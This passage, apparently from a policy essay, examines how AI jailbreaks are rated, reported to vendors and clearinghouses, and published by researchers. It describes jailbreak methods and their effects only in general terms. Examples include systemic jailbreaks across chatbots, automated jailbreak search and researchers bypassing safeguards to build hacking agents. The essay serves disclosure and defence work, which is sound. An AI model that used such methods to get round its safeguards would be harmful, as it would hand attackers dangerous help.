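The ban on lowering a level is a sensible precaution, since the vendor doing the grading usually wants a low result. But the vendor also chooses the four scores that produce the provisional level, so it could still play down a jailbreak, most effectively by giving it zero for capability gain.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

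Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component used by a vast number of programs, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool or model could, an attacker would have gained a way into much of the world's software, so the jailbreak would rate as severe. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so if a jailbroken model found it today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would rate as CJS-0.

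This is a sound way to measure what a jailbreak adds, and it shows why a rating needs a date. In the dispute of June 2026, the capability gain was zero if only the results in the Amazon report count, because weaker models could match them. In that case, scoring should have stopped there. The score would be higher if the technique also unlocked harder tasks, which testers could check by trying it on them.

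The choice of baseline remains open to dispute. If a company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers can use it instead, so similar jailbreaks of every other model count as less severe. Each vendor can then truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds little, even as the total danger grows. A grader also has to decide whether a rival model counts as an existing tool if an attacker must jailbreak it first. If it does, a prompt that works on every leading model could score zero on all of them, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. To prevent this, graders should compare a jailbroken model only with what other tools provide without a jailbreak.

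### What posting a prompt does to its score

Public sharing affects discoverability more directly than it affects the other axes. For example, a jailbreak might get a model to write working exploits for several types of flaw, but need some skill to use. If each axis again has a maximum of 4, it might score 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 2 for ease of weaponization. The finder first reports it in confidence and later posts it on a forum.

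| | Kept confidential | Posted publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 7 | 11 |

Posting the prompt raises the sum by four points, although the model and the prompt are unchanged. It would add the same four points to any jailbreak that had scored zero for discoverability, unless its capability gain was also zero. A jailbreak with zero capability gain would stay at CJS-0 however many people copied it.

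The increase is reasonable because more people can now use the prompt. But if the vendor deals with higher-rated jailbreaks sooner, a finder whose private report has gone unanswered can get a faster response by posting the prompt. Schneier defended the threat of publication as a way to make software companies act, but publishing a jailbreak gives strangers a working attack. A vendor can weaken the incentive to publish by promising every private reporter a reply and a decision by a fixed date. It can also base payment and credit on the first three axes, so that publicity doesn't increase either, and use discoverability only to decide how urgently to respond.

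Including discoverability in a severity rating could also let a vendor lower the rating without fixing anything, by binding the finder with an NDA and scoring discoverability as zero. A low score may also be wrong, since some users deliberately keep their prompts off public forums.

Anthropic's wording makes this problem worse. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public. A simple jailbreak reported in confidence fits both descriptions. Such cases are probably common, because simple public techniques can be enough to build even a universal jailbreak. Using the higher score would be safer, because someone else could find the same jailbreak even if the first finder keeps it secret.

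Outside testing could make discoverability easier to estimate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of four leading models under identical conditions and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A low cost would be good evidence that others will soon find similar jailbreaks, whatever the first finder has promised. But the estimate is for a model rather than a particular prompt, so a grader would still need to judge how unusual the reported technique is.

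### Who grades, and who owns the scale

Even with a published scale, vendors still grade themselves and have reasons to rate jailbreaks low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want other companies to join the work, but they also cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices. Its summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that indicates "little external input". Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades cover much more than jailbreak reports, so they show a general shortage of outside checking but don't prove that vendors underrate jailbreaks.

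Outsiders can check some of a vendor's figures. Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI independently verified how often Anthropic's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique, although Anthropic does not say so. Measuring how often a filter works is easier than judging how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, which requires specialists who can see the model's answers. The appeals to independent experts that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would provide this expert review for disputed cases, and an independent grader could provide it for all cases.

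The companies drafting CJS also sell the models it would be used to judge, and Resilient Cyber argues that a scale they own will lack credibility. It would prefer to merge the work with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, from the security non-profit OWASP. AIVSS covers many kinds of AI flaws, including poisoned training data and misbehaving agents, and its founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's author is also a founding member, and so has an interest in the system succeeding. Its broader membership is an advantage, but a scale designed for so many kinds of flaws may be less precise about jailbreaks.

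In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three CJS axes. If the members adopt it, finders will be able to compare ratings across several major vendors, which CJS alone could not guarantee. But the forum represents the companies whose models it would rate, so the conflict of interest remains. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House is keeping its own framework for evaluating leading models private, so it has not supplied a public alternative.

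### What the axes leave out

Resilient Cyber's main technical criticism is that CJS ignores where a model is used. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that can change a company's live systems. The setting matters a great deal for prompt injection attacks on AI agents, but less for the jailbreaks that worried officials in June, because a user who wants help attacking a third party can choose whichever service gives the best help.

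A more serious omission is that none of the four axes records whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, although EPSS showed how valuable such information is for software. Vendors of hosted models can collect it by searching their own logs for a posted prompt and its close variants. They could treat confirmed misuse as a reason to raise the jailbreak's severity level.

CJS also measures breadth by the number of tasks and targets, not the number of vendors affected. The *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, from the AI security company 0DIN, instead compares jailbreak tactics across models as well as topics and scenarios. Each part of the test scores how much prohibited content a model gives out from 0 to 100, and these scores feed into an overall rating from 0 to 10 (Thal, 2026). This is easier to repeat than a judgment about uplift. But the amount of prohibited content is a poor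 measure of danger, because a model that recites a textbook could score high without giving an attacker anything new.

### Biological and chemical risks

JEF includes tests for chemical and biological threats, whereas CJS covers only cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to publish rubrics for both kinds of harm that draw on existing standards such as BioTIER. The five-question target in OpenAI's bio bounty does not distinguish a moderately useful set of answers from a catastrophic one.

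A vendor could not apply the CJS axes to biology unchanged. Breadth would need a different meaning, because a jailbreak that helped with every step of making one weapon could be extremely dangerous even if it worked for nothing else. Capability gain would be harder to judge, because graders cannot safely test the instructions a jailbroken model produces.

The severity of a biological jailbreak would probably fall more slowly than in the Log4Shell example, because instructions for a weapon keep working. The jailbreak might keep a high rating for years. Its capability gain could still fall to zero if the same instructions became available elsewhere, but the danger would then be greater than before. A CJS-0 rating would mean only that blocking the jailbreak no longer helps much.

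## Reporting one jailbreak to every affected vendor

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but each vendor's reporting channel reaches only that vendor. A finder who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Many finders don't know where to report, and some post the jailbreak on social media instead.

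The forms also differ widely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems that developers, security agencies and incident databases use or have proposed for collecting reports of AI flaws. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, although people who handle reports said they needed this information to set priorities. Without it, a vendor may treat a prompt that thousands of people can copy as no more urgent than one known to a single researcher.

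The survey found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. A vendor has little commercial reason to help a rival, and the NDA on a private bounty may prevent the finder from reporting the jailbreak to other vendors.

### How CERT/CC handles a flaw in many products

Software companies have faced this problem for years. In *Insights*, Moussouris traces disclosure to many parties back to a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. In such cases, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can act as a go-between.

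The finder describes the flaw on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, with a working demonstration if possible. The finder may use a pseudonym and can ask CERT/CC not to give vendors their contact details. If CERT/CC takes the case, it contacts the affected vendors and adds them and the finder to a shared case on its online platform, VINCE. CERT/CC adopted this arrangement so that the parties could exchange information faster, without a coordinator moderating every conversation. CERT/CC then publishes a note about the flaw that lists the vendors and any statements they have made.

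CERT/CC has already used this procedure for jailbreaks. Its note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two methods, each from a different finder. One worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other worked on seven of the eight. CERT/CC notified five vendors on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published the note on 25 April. The first five vendors had 50 days to respond before publication, while X had 17. Microsoft's Copilot was among the affected services, but the note does not record anyone notifying Microsoft.

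The note includes a statement from only one vendor, DeepSeek, which called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in its system's architecture. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by one of the jailbreaks but listed it among the affected services elsewhere in the note. It recorded the other six vendors' status as "unknown". CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had changed their services to block the jailbreaks but didn't say which vendors, so readers can't tell which models were still vulnerable.

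Even so, the finders did not have to contact seven companies themselves, and the vendors' silence did not stop publication. A coordinator can also help when a company has no reporting channel. Under guidance that CISA and its partners issued in July 2026, an outside coordinator can replace or supplement a company's own programme, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026).

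### FLARE-AI: one form for many recipients

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a free, open-source tool that turns one form into a report for many organisations. Anyone can use it, anonymously if they wish. It accepts every kind of AI flaw, so someone who finds a jailbreak doesn't have to work out whether it counts as a vulnerability.

The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions on the form: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities and accepts no report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions follow. A jailbreak with no known misuse should produce a vulnerability report.

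Only six fields are compulsory, covering basic facts such as the affected system, a description of the flaw and the kinds of harm it could cause. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting files, whether the flaw is public and when the finder intends to publish. The result is a file that both people and software can read. FLARE-AI suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it, based on the models the finder has named. The finder can change this selection, or download the file and send it privately.

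CERT/CC is one of the possible recipients. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports sent there enter VINCE, where specialists review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This review matters because FLARE-AI routes reports based on what the finder enters, and somebody who has tested a prompt only on Claude will probably name only Claude. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project from Carnegie Mellon, says finders generally don't check whether other vendors' systems have the same weakness. Some academics who tried the prototype were also unsure how to report a flaw in several models.

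The evidence so far is about whether people can use the form. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had already found. The researchers complained about ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, and the team fixed both. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or vendors to fix them sooner.

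The tool's usefulness depends heavily on the companies that receive its reports. When Zhu and colleagues released it on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but advising does not commit a company to act on reports. Google could accept a FLARE-AI report and still treat jailbreaks as outside its reward programme. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that smaller developers may also find it harder to connect their systems.

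### Sharing among members, agencies and customers

Vendors can also exchange jailbreaks directly. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes an early pilot in which AI companies would disclose significant risks and fixes to one another. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement now lets its members share jailbreak data. This is probably the quickest way to pass on a dangerous prompt, because the companies already employ people who handle such material. But members choose what to share, so an outside finder can't be sure that a vendor will pass the report on, and vendors outside the forum may not hear about it. There are no public figures on how often members use the agreement.

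The US government has its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, but built it to collect reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July under Executive Order 14409. AI models have made software flaws much easier to find, so several teams may scan the same program and flood its maintainers with reports of the same flaw. Gold Eagle is meant to reduce this duplication. According to ExecutiveGov, it checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, and the reports that qualify become cases in VINCE.

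Jailbreaks are outside Gold Eagle's stated purpose, and the executive order's framework for testing leading models is separate, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out. A finder can still report a jailbreak to CERT/CC, as happened in 2025. But CISA began using its own platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and planned to transfer its active cases over the following weeks, according to Poireault's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). CERT/CC told finders that all reports to CISA would have to go through VINCE-NT after 17 November, so a finder who wants both bodies to act may need to report the jailbreak twice.

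Gold Eagle may also be less powerful than its launch suggested. It coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Cybersecurity Dive noted that industry had already created two similar schemes, Akrites and Athena. If several clearinghouses also emerged for jailbreaks, finders would have to choose between them as they now choose between vendors.

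Gold Eagle also relies on legal protections that may not extend to jailbreaks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some liability and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, warned in early September that the act would expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it. Even with the act in force, competitors might reasonably claim its protection when they share a jailbreak that produces malware, but might have a weaker claim when the jailbreak produces instructions for a chemical weapon.

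Mozilla's 0DIN is a commercial alternative. It pays finders for jailbreaks of many companies' models, passes the reports to vendors and sells other customers access to them. Its *Public Disclosures* page lists 92 public reports and 796 hidden ones, so about 90% of the collection is closed to non-customers. Subscribers get "hundreds of days of early access", which would let a company that runs a chatbot on someone else's model add filters before a jailbreak becomes public.

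This gives 0DIN a source of income that doesn't depend on the vendors whose models it tests. But it also gives 0DIN a reason to delay publication, because customers would pay less for reports that everyone could soon read for free. Each customer could also leak a working attack. CERT/CC published its note on the 2025 jailbreaks 50 days after its first notifications, a far shorter delay than 0DIN advertises.

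### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a separate organisation to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would have four functions:

1. **Intake.** Users and researchers could report jailbreaks of released models at any time of year. The organisation would check their identities and have them accept an NDA with the limits and exceptions that the two men want from vendors.
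2. **Grading.** Staff would apply a single rubric, written with input from all the leading developers. Outside specialists would check any model answers that appeared to meet it.
3. **Embargo.** The organisation would tell all affected vendors and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the vendors a limited period to respond. It could also host shared data for training classifiers.
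4. **Publication.** After the embargo, finders would receive a bounty and could publish their work with credit. The organisation would release figures on the frequency and severity of jailbreaks and the time each model's vendor took to fix them.

The statistics would fill a gap, but a count of reported jailbreaks could mislead, because a popular model attracts more testers and could have more reports even if its safeguards were better. The time to fix is a fairer measure, but the organisation would have to decide what success rate counts as fixed and run the tests itself. Otherwise, each vendor could choose the definition that made it look fastest.

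Notifying the government at the same time as vendors is the riskiest part of the plan. After the Fable 5 shutdown, a vendor might reasonably fear that joining would regularly give officials reasons to withdraw its models. The organisation could reduce this fear by sending officials only the severity and dates of most reports, and full details only when a jailbreak passed a published threshold. That would work only if the government also published what it might do with those details.

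### Who would pay and who could take part

The two men expect participating AI companies to pay for the bounties. The cost seems manageable for companies that already run bounties, but how they split it would affect their behaviour. If a vendor paid for every jailbreak of its own model, it would save money when the organisation rejected reports or graded them low. A fixed annual contribution based on revenue would avoid this. Companies that refused to contribute should still receive warnings, since withholding them would leave their users' requests unprotected and give attackers a model to exploit. Some companies would then take the warnings without paying. Public money could cover the basic service, as it does at CERT/CC, which CISA sponsors, but government funding might make finders and foreign vendors trust the service less.

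Identity checks create a similar difficulty because they would exclude finders who work under a pseudonym, as many jailbreakers do. Someone who has only seen a prompt on a forum also has little reason to prove their identity to report it. The organisation could accept anonymous reports, as FLARE-AI does, and check identities only when a finder wants a reward or access to confidential material, such as other people's reports.

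Deciding which vendors may receive reports is harder. A prompt that works on several models gives every vendor that receives it a working attack on its competitors. CERT/CC notified DeepSeek on the same day as OpenAI, which was sensible because both had users to protect. For a jailbreak that draws out weapons instructions, a clearinghouse might first send a small vendor only a description and run the test on the vendor's model for them. It could send the full prompt after checking who would receive it.

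### Securing the collection

A clearinghouse would also hold an unusually valuable collection of working attacks. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central store would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI creates the report without keeping a copy by default. The finder decides who receives it. However, their technical appendix also describes a way for organisations to retrieve and export reports in bulk, which seems to require a store somewhere.

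Keeping nothing also makes it impossible to recognise duplicates, because there is nothing to compare new reports with. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that many reports of the same flaw, with slightly different wording, could overwhelm recipients. This is especially likely with a popular forum prompt, which hundreds of people might report. Checking whether an old jailbreak works on a new model also requires a record of the jailbreak. The statistics require only dates, severity ratings and the names of the affected models.

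The organisation could therefore keep these records separate from the prompts and delete dangerous answers once specialists had graded them. It would have to keep some prompts for retesting, but could store them on machines without an internet connection and limit access to a few staff. Someone who broke into the reporting website would then not get every jailbreak the organisation had received, though theft would still be possible.

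### When an embargo should end for open-weight models

A clearinghouse can notify an open-weight model's maker and the largest hosting companies, but it has no list of everyone who has downloaded a copy. Trying to reach them all would amount to publishing the jailbreak.

If the clearinghouse waited until every copy was safe, it would never publish anything about a jailbreak that affected both open-weight and hosted models. It makes more sense to base the deadline on the companies that can still act, then publish the jailbreak's existence and severity while withholding the prompt. Secrecy protects less here because people with the technical skill can often retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so they don't need a jailbreak. Delaying publication helps mainly by protecting hosted models that share the weakness and by hindering attackers without that skill.

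### Compulsory reporting to the state

All these arrangements are voluntary for vendors, but China has a compulsory system for software. Since September 2021, its rules on network product vulnerabilities have required hardware and software suppliers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The rules also restrict early publication and forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation or person other than the product's supplier. A researcher in China could therefore report an undisclosed flaw in American software to its vendor, but not to a clearinghouse such as CERT/CC.

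The rules don't mention language models or jailbreaks. They would probably cover a flaw that let an intruder read other people's conversations with a chatbot, since this is an ordinary software vulnerability. It is much less clear that they cover a prompt that gets the chatbot to give a forbidden answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made a similar distinction when it told CERT/CC that the problem was a jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. If Chinese regulators accept that distinction, DeepSeek would have no duty under these rules to report jailbreaks.

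The European Union's AI Act has a narrower reporting requirement. Its Article 73, which Longpre and colleagues cite as an example of mandatory incident reporting, covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. A jailbreak that a researcher has only demonstrated would not normally have to be reported, because it has not yet caused serious harm.

Extending a two-day reporting duty to jailbreaks would stop vendors from keeping serious reports to themselves, as they can under voluntary schemes. But vendors could report a jailbreak to the state without other vendors hearing about it. The duty would also give a government early access to working attacks on models, which its own hackers might want to use. Google has already caught state-backed groups trying to get past Gemini's safeguards, and a collection of jailbreaks that vendors had to report would be useful to them. A safer duty would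 require vendors to send serious jailbreaks that affect several vendors to an independent clearinghouse, and give the state only what it needs to check that they have done so.

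## What researchers publish and what they hold back

Researchers who find a jailbreak mostly decide for themselves how much of it to publish. A paper can be more useful to an attacker than a forum post, because it explains why a method works and often comes with software that runs it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers had no settled view on whether to notify companies before publication, or whether to release findings, methods or prompts at all. Two years later, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a review of one family of attacks, still found mixed practice, with some papers releasing code openly, some delaying it and some including a statement on disclosure. It called for a more uniform norm but took no position on which practice is right.

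### The choices open to an author

Researchers can publish all of their material. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, came with jailbreak prompts, attack code and the models' answers. It acknowledges that this material could help people misuse models, but argues that reproducible comparisons and better tests of defences justify the release.

Redaction is more cautious than full publication. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) includes cleaned-up prompts and the scoring rules in its public material, while the full transcripts go only to peer reviewers and the affected vendors, under restrictions.

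A paper can also describe a jailbreak in general terms. *ADVERSA* (2026), which tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names the broad kinds of pretext that worked but not their wording. Researchers can request the withheld material. Vendors were not told about the results before publication, on the grounds that the pretexts were already well known. This is a weak reason, because a vendor may believe it has already blocked a familiar pretext and would want to know that it still works on the current model.

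Some authors release their tools but share the attacks only on request. *REPRO* (2026) describes a system that searches for jailbreaks automatically. Its source code, strategy library and starting prompts are public, but only vendors whose models were tested can request the full set of attacks it found. This restriction protects less than it seems to, because anyone with the code and enough computing budget can run a similar search. Vendors that haven't read the paper also won't know to request the attacks.

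Finally, researchers can give vendors time to fix a flaw before publishing. Gasmi and colleagues told vendors about the most serious flaws within 48 hours and set a 90-day embargo. *Whisper Leak* (2025), which concerns a privacy flaw and not a jailbreak, was published in November, after 28 AI providers were notified in June. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the flaw by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never answered.

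*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attacks that the research team reported to AI companies. The team sent OpenAI a full transcript in May 2026, and OpenAI's support staff passed the findings on. The team also wrote to individual safety researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers, and one answered. It held its findings back to give the companies time, noting that such attacks are complex to fix.

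Notifying vendors doesn't commit researchers to waiting before they share prompts. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that its team contacted OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026. Disclosure was still under way when the team submitted the paper, which provides a database of prompt templates.

### What papers on hacking agents report

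The best count of what researchers publish and hold back comes from a related field, the study of AI agents that attack computer systems. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examines 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each presenting such an agent. Of these, 35 came from a search of Scopus, a database of published research, and the other 19, all preprints, came from following citations to two early papers.

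Two researchers assessed each paper on 11 points, such as whether it acknowledges that criminals could use the agent, gives defenders advice, or releases code. One researcher coded all the papers, two language models then did the same as a check, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. The codes record only what a paper reports, so a team that told a vendor privately but didn't mention it in the paper would not get credit for it.

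Researchers released something an attacker could use for 27 of the 54 papers. They published their code for 21 and printed offensive prompts without the full code in the other six. For the remaining 27, they released neither code nor offensive prompts. Only four of these papers cited security as the reason or offered restricted access. The other 23 did not mention availability, and some of the researchers may just not have got round to publishing their code.

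| | Released code or prompts (27 papers) | Withheld both (27 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged possible misuse | 19 (70%) | 12 (44%) |
| Offered a concrete countermeasure | 4 (15%) | 4 (15%) |
| Offered a concrete countermeasure or general security advice | 11 (41%) | 7 (26%) |

A concrete countermeasure here means reporting a flaw, restricting access to the agent, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. In the group that withheld code and prompts, the only concrete countermeasure was withholding them. The gap in the last row is only four papers and could easily be due to chance. Still, the figures don't support the idea that researchers who publish their code think less about misuse than those who don't.

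In nine of the 54 papers, researchers got past a model's safeguards to make the agent work, and none of these papers reported telling the model's vendor. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to regard bypassing safeguards as a by-product of their work rather than a finding worth reporting. For three other papers, researchers did contact vendors, but about dangerous abilities they had observed.

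The survey covers research on offensive agents, not jailbreak papers as a whole. Researchers building a hacking agent use a jailbreak as a tool. Those whose main result is a jailbreak may be more likely to report it to the vendor, as several did in the papers described above. Nobody appears to have counted how many jailbreak papers notified vendors.

### What conferences require

Conferences can influence what researchers publish and hold back because researchers need their papers accepted. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. All six reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, and four required or encouraged coordinated disclosure in some circumstances. Only USENIX Security required every paper to address how to reduce the harm it might cause.

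USENIX Security also pushes authors to publish their artifacts, meaning the code, data and other material behind a paper. In 2026, USENIX said it would reject even provisionally accepted papers that withheld artifacts without a satisfactory reason. Final papers had to include an ethics appendix and an "open science" appendix listing what the authors had released.

For its 2027 conference, USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional, though strongly encouraged, and kept the open science appendix compulsory. Authors may withhold artifacts because of "adversarial risk", which would cover a working jailbreak prompt, but they have to explain that decision. Authors who release the prompt don't have to write anything about the harm it could do. This makes release the default, although reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject it.

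The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has a stricter rule on telling vendors about vulnerabilities. For its 2027 meeting, authors must do so by the rebuttal deadline, when their answers to reviewers' questions are due, unless the chairs allow more time in an exceptional case. Reviewers may count a failure to disclose against the paper. The rule covers "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which seems broad enough to include jailbreaks. However, authors could argue, as some vendors do, that a jailbreak is not a vulnerability.

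Conferences have less control over timing. Authors can ask USENIX to embargo an accepted paper until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027, about seven months after the first group of final papers is due. But both conferences allow preprints during review, so a jailbreak may be public before anyone has assessed the ethics of publishing it.

Written impact statements may not change much either. Happe and Cito cite an earlier study of these statements at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as evidence that a norm alone does not get researchers to address harm. They want conferences to ask what authors did to prevent misuse and what risk remains. For jailbreak papers, a conference could ask for the date each affected vendor received the prompt. Reviewers could check that much more easily than a general discussion of ethics.

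### The case for publishing the prompt

Other researchers need the prompts to check a result. Small changes in wording can greatly alter how often a jailbreak works, so readers must take a success rate on trust if the paper omits the text. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warned that researchers unsure of the rules may be too cautious and share findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce and delays public awareness of the most sensitive problems.

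Shared prompts also let anyone compare models and defences by running the same attacks on each. JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, requires people who submit attacks to release them. But a public benchmark can become less useful over time, because a vendor can train its model on the published prompts and get a better score without making the model any harder to jailbreak in other ways.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave this as one reason for keeping their attacks secret. They tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They selected 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and sent each model both the plain requests and versions altered with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the altered ones. They published each model's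 overall grade and the broad categories of attack, but not the prompts, the code or the specific attacks in each category.

Withholding evidence makes the result harder to check. Maple and colleagues keep the full evidence and let authorised auditors and researchers examine it under controlled conditions. The access they had reported by October 2026 included a review of the attack code by one member organisation of the consortium. That is better than no outside check, but an independent critic would have more confidence in a reviewer from outside the consortium.

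Disclosure made software companies patch faster, which gives some support to the argument that publication puts pressure on vendors, but there is no comparable measurement for jailbreaks. Publication also reaches defenders whom the finder never thought to contact and who would not see a report sent only to OpenAI. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, collect new jailbreaks from preprints and security forums, as well as from customers and their own tests.

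### The case for holding it back

Anyone can copy a full jailbreak prompt and use it the day it is published, while the vendor may need weeks to respond. If the prompt also works on other models, every affected vendor has to respond, including those with no reporting channel.

Because publication is also irreversible, Maple and colleagues judged each release by its worst realistic harm, not the harm they expected in a typical case. One factor they considered was whether an attacker mainly lacks information or materials. This distinction is useful for jailbreak papers because a prompt that draws out knowledge about a biological weapon is more dangerous if most attackers lack only that knowledge than if they also lack the equipment.

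Maple and colleagues did not treat secrecy as always safer, even for the most sensitive subject, child sexual exploitation. Child-safety experts told them that organisations fighting it would benefit from seeing how each model performed in that category. They expect to publish those results in later versions, once they can give margins of error. The results contain no prompts, so they can help these organisations decide where to focus without giving anyone an attack to use.

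Withholding the prompt while publishing a description offers less protection than it once did. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable attacks. The system is meant to help researchers compare attacks under the same conditions, but according to the paper's impact statement, it may also make misuse easier. A detailed account of a method may therefore be enough for an attacker with good software. To protect people by redacting a paper, researchers have to leave out both the prompt and the steps needed to rebuild it, so readers learn less about why the safeguards failed.

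### Blocking a class of attack from a few examples

Much of this dispute depends on how quickly vendors can respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply to Google rests on the idea that a few examples are enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested that idea in *Rapid Response*, using three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Researchers gave a defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example, using the same strategy to ask for different kinds of harm. The researchers trained a safety classifier on these variations and on harmless requests, then tested it against new attacks.

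The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6% on average. For modified versions of the strategies, which the classifier had not seen, it fell by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. When the classifier trained without the variations, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when it trained on the full set.

The experiment supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave if "block" means stopping most attacks of a known kind. It doesn't show that vendors can stop a new kind, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works might design a way around it. They also think rapid response works better against attackers who need many answers than against those who can do serious damage with one.

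Later work suggests that some jailbreaks take longer to learn. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that reached its best performance against unfamiliar attacks after a median of two training updates, though the slowest case took 38. Its performance on the more complex attacks often levelled off below its performance on simpler ones.

Sangfor's experience is more informative about speed, because the company uses its system with real customers. Once staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, the system generates about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, and retrains a small classifier. Ming and colleagues, some of whom work at Sangfor, report that this takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human effort. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours, and a single threat could occupy the team for a few days to a couple of weeks.

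Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. Some of these were new topics for the classifier to block, such as help with gambling, rather than jailbreaks. The process starts only after staff confirm a threat, so it does nothing about a jailbreak that nobody has noticed. A large vendor would probably need longer to check that a new classifier didn't interfere with millions of ordinary requests.

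These results are a strong argument for giving vendors examples but a weaker one for publishing them. A finder can send 30 examples to a vendor in confidence, and they will be just as useful for training the classifier as published ones. Publication helps only defenders outside that exchange, and a dataset restricted to vetted users could reach many of them. However, fast repairs make publication less dangerous because copied prompts stop working sooner.

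### A worked release decision

A simple calculation can show how fast a repair has to be. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has measured how often people misuse a jailbreak before and after publication.

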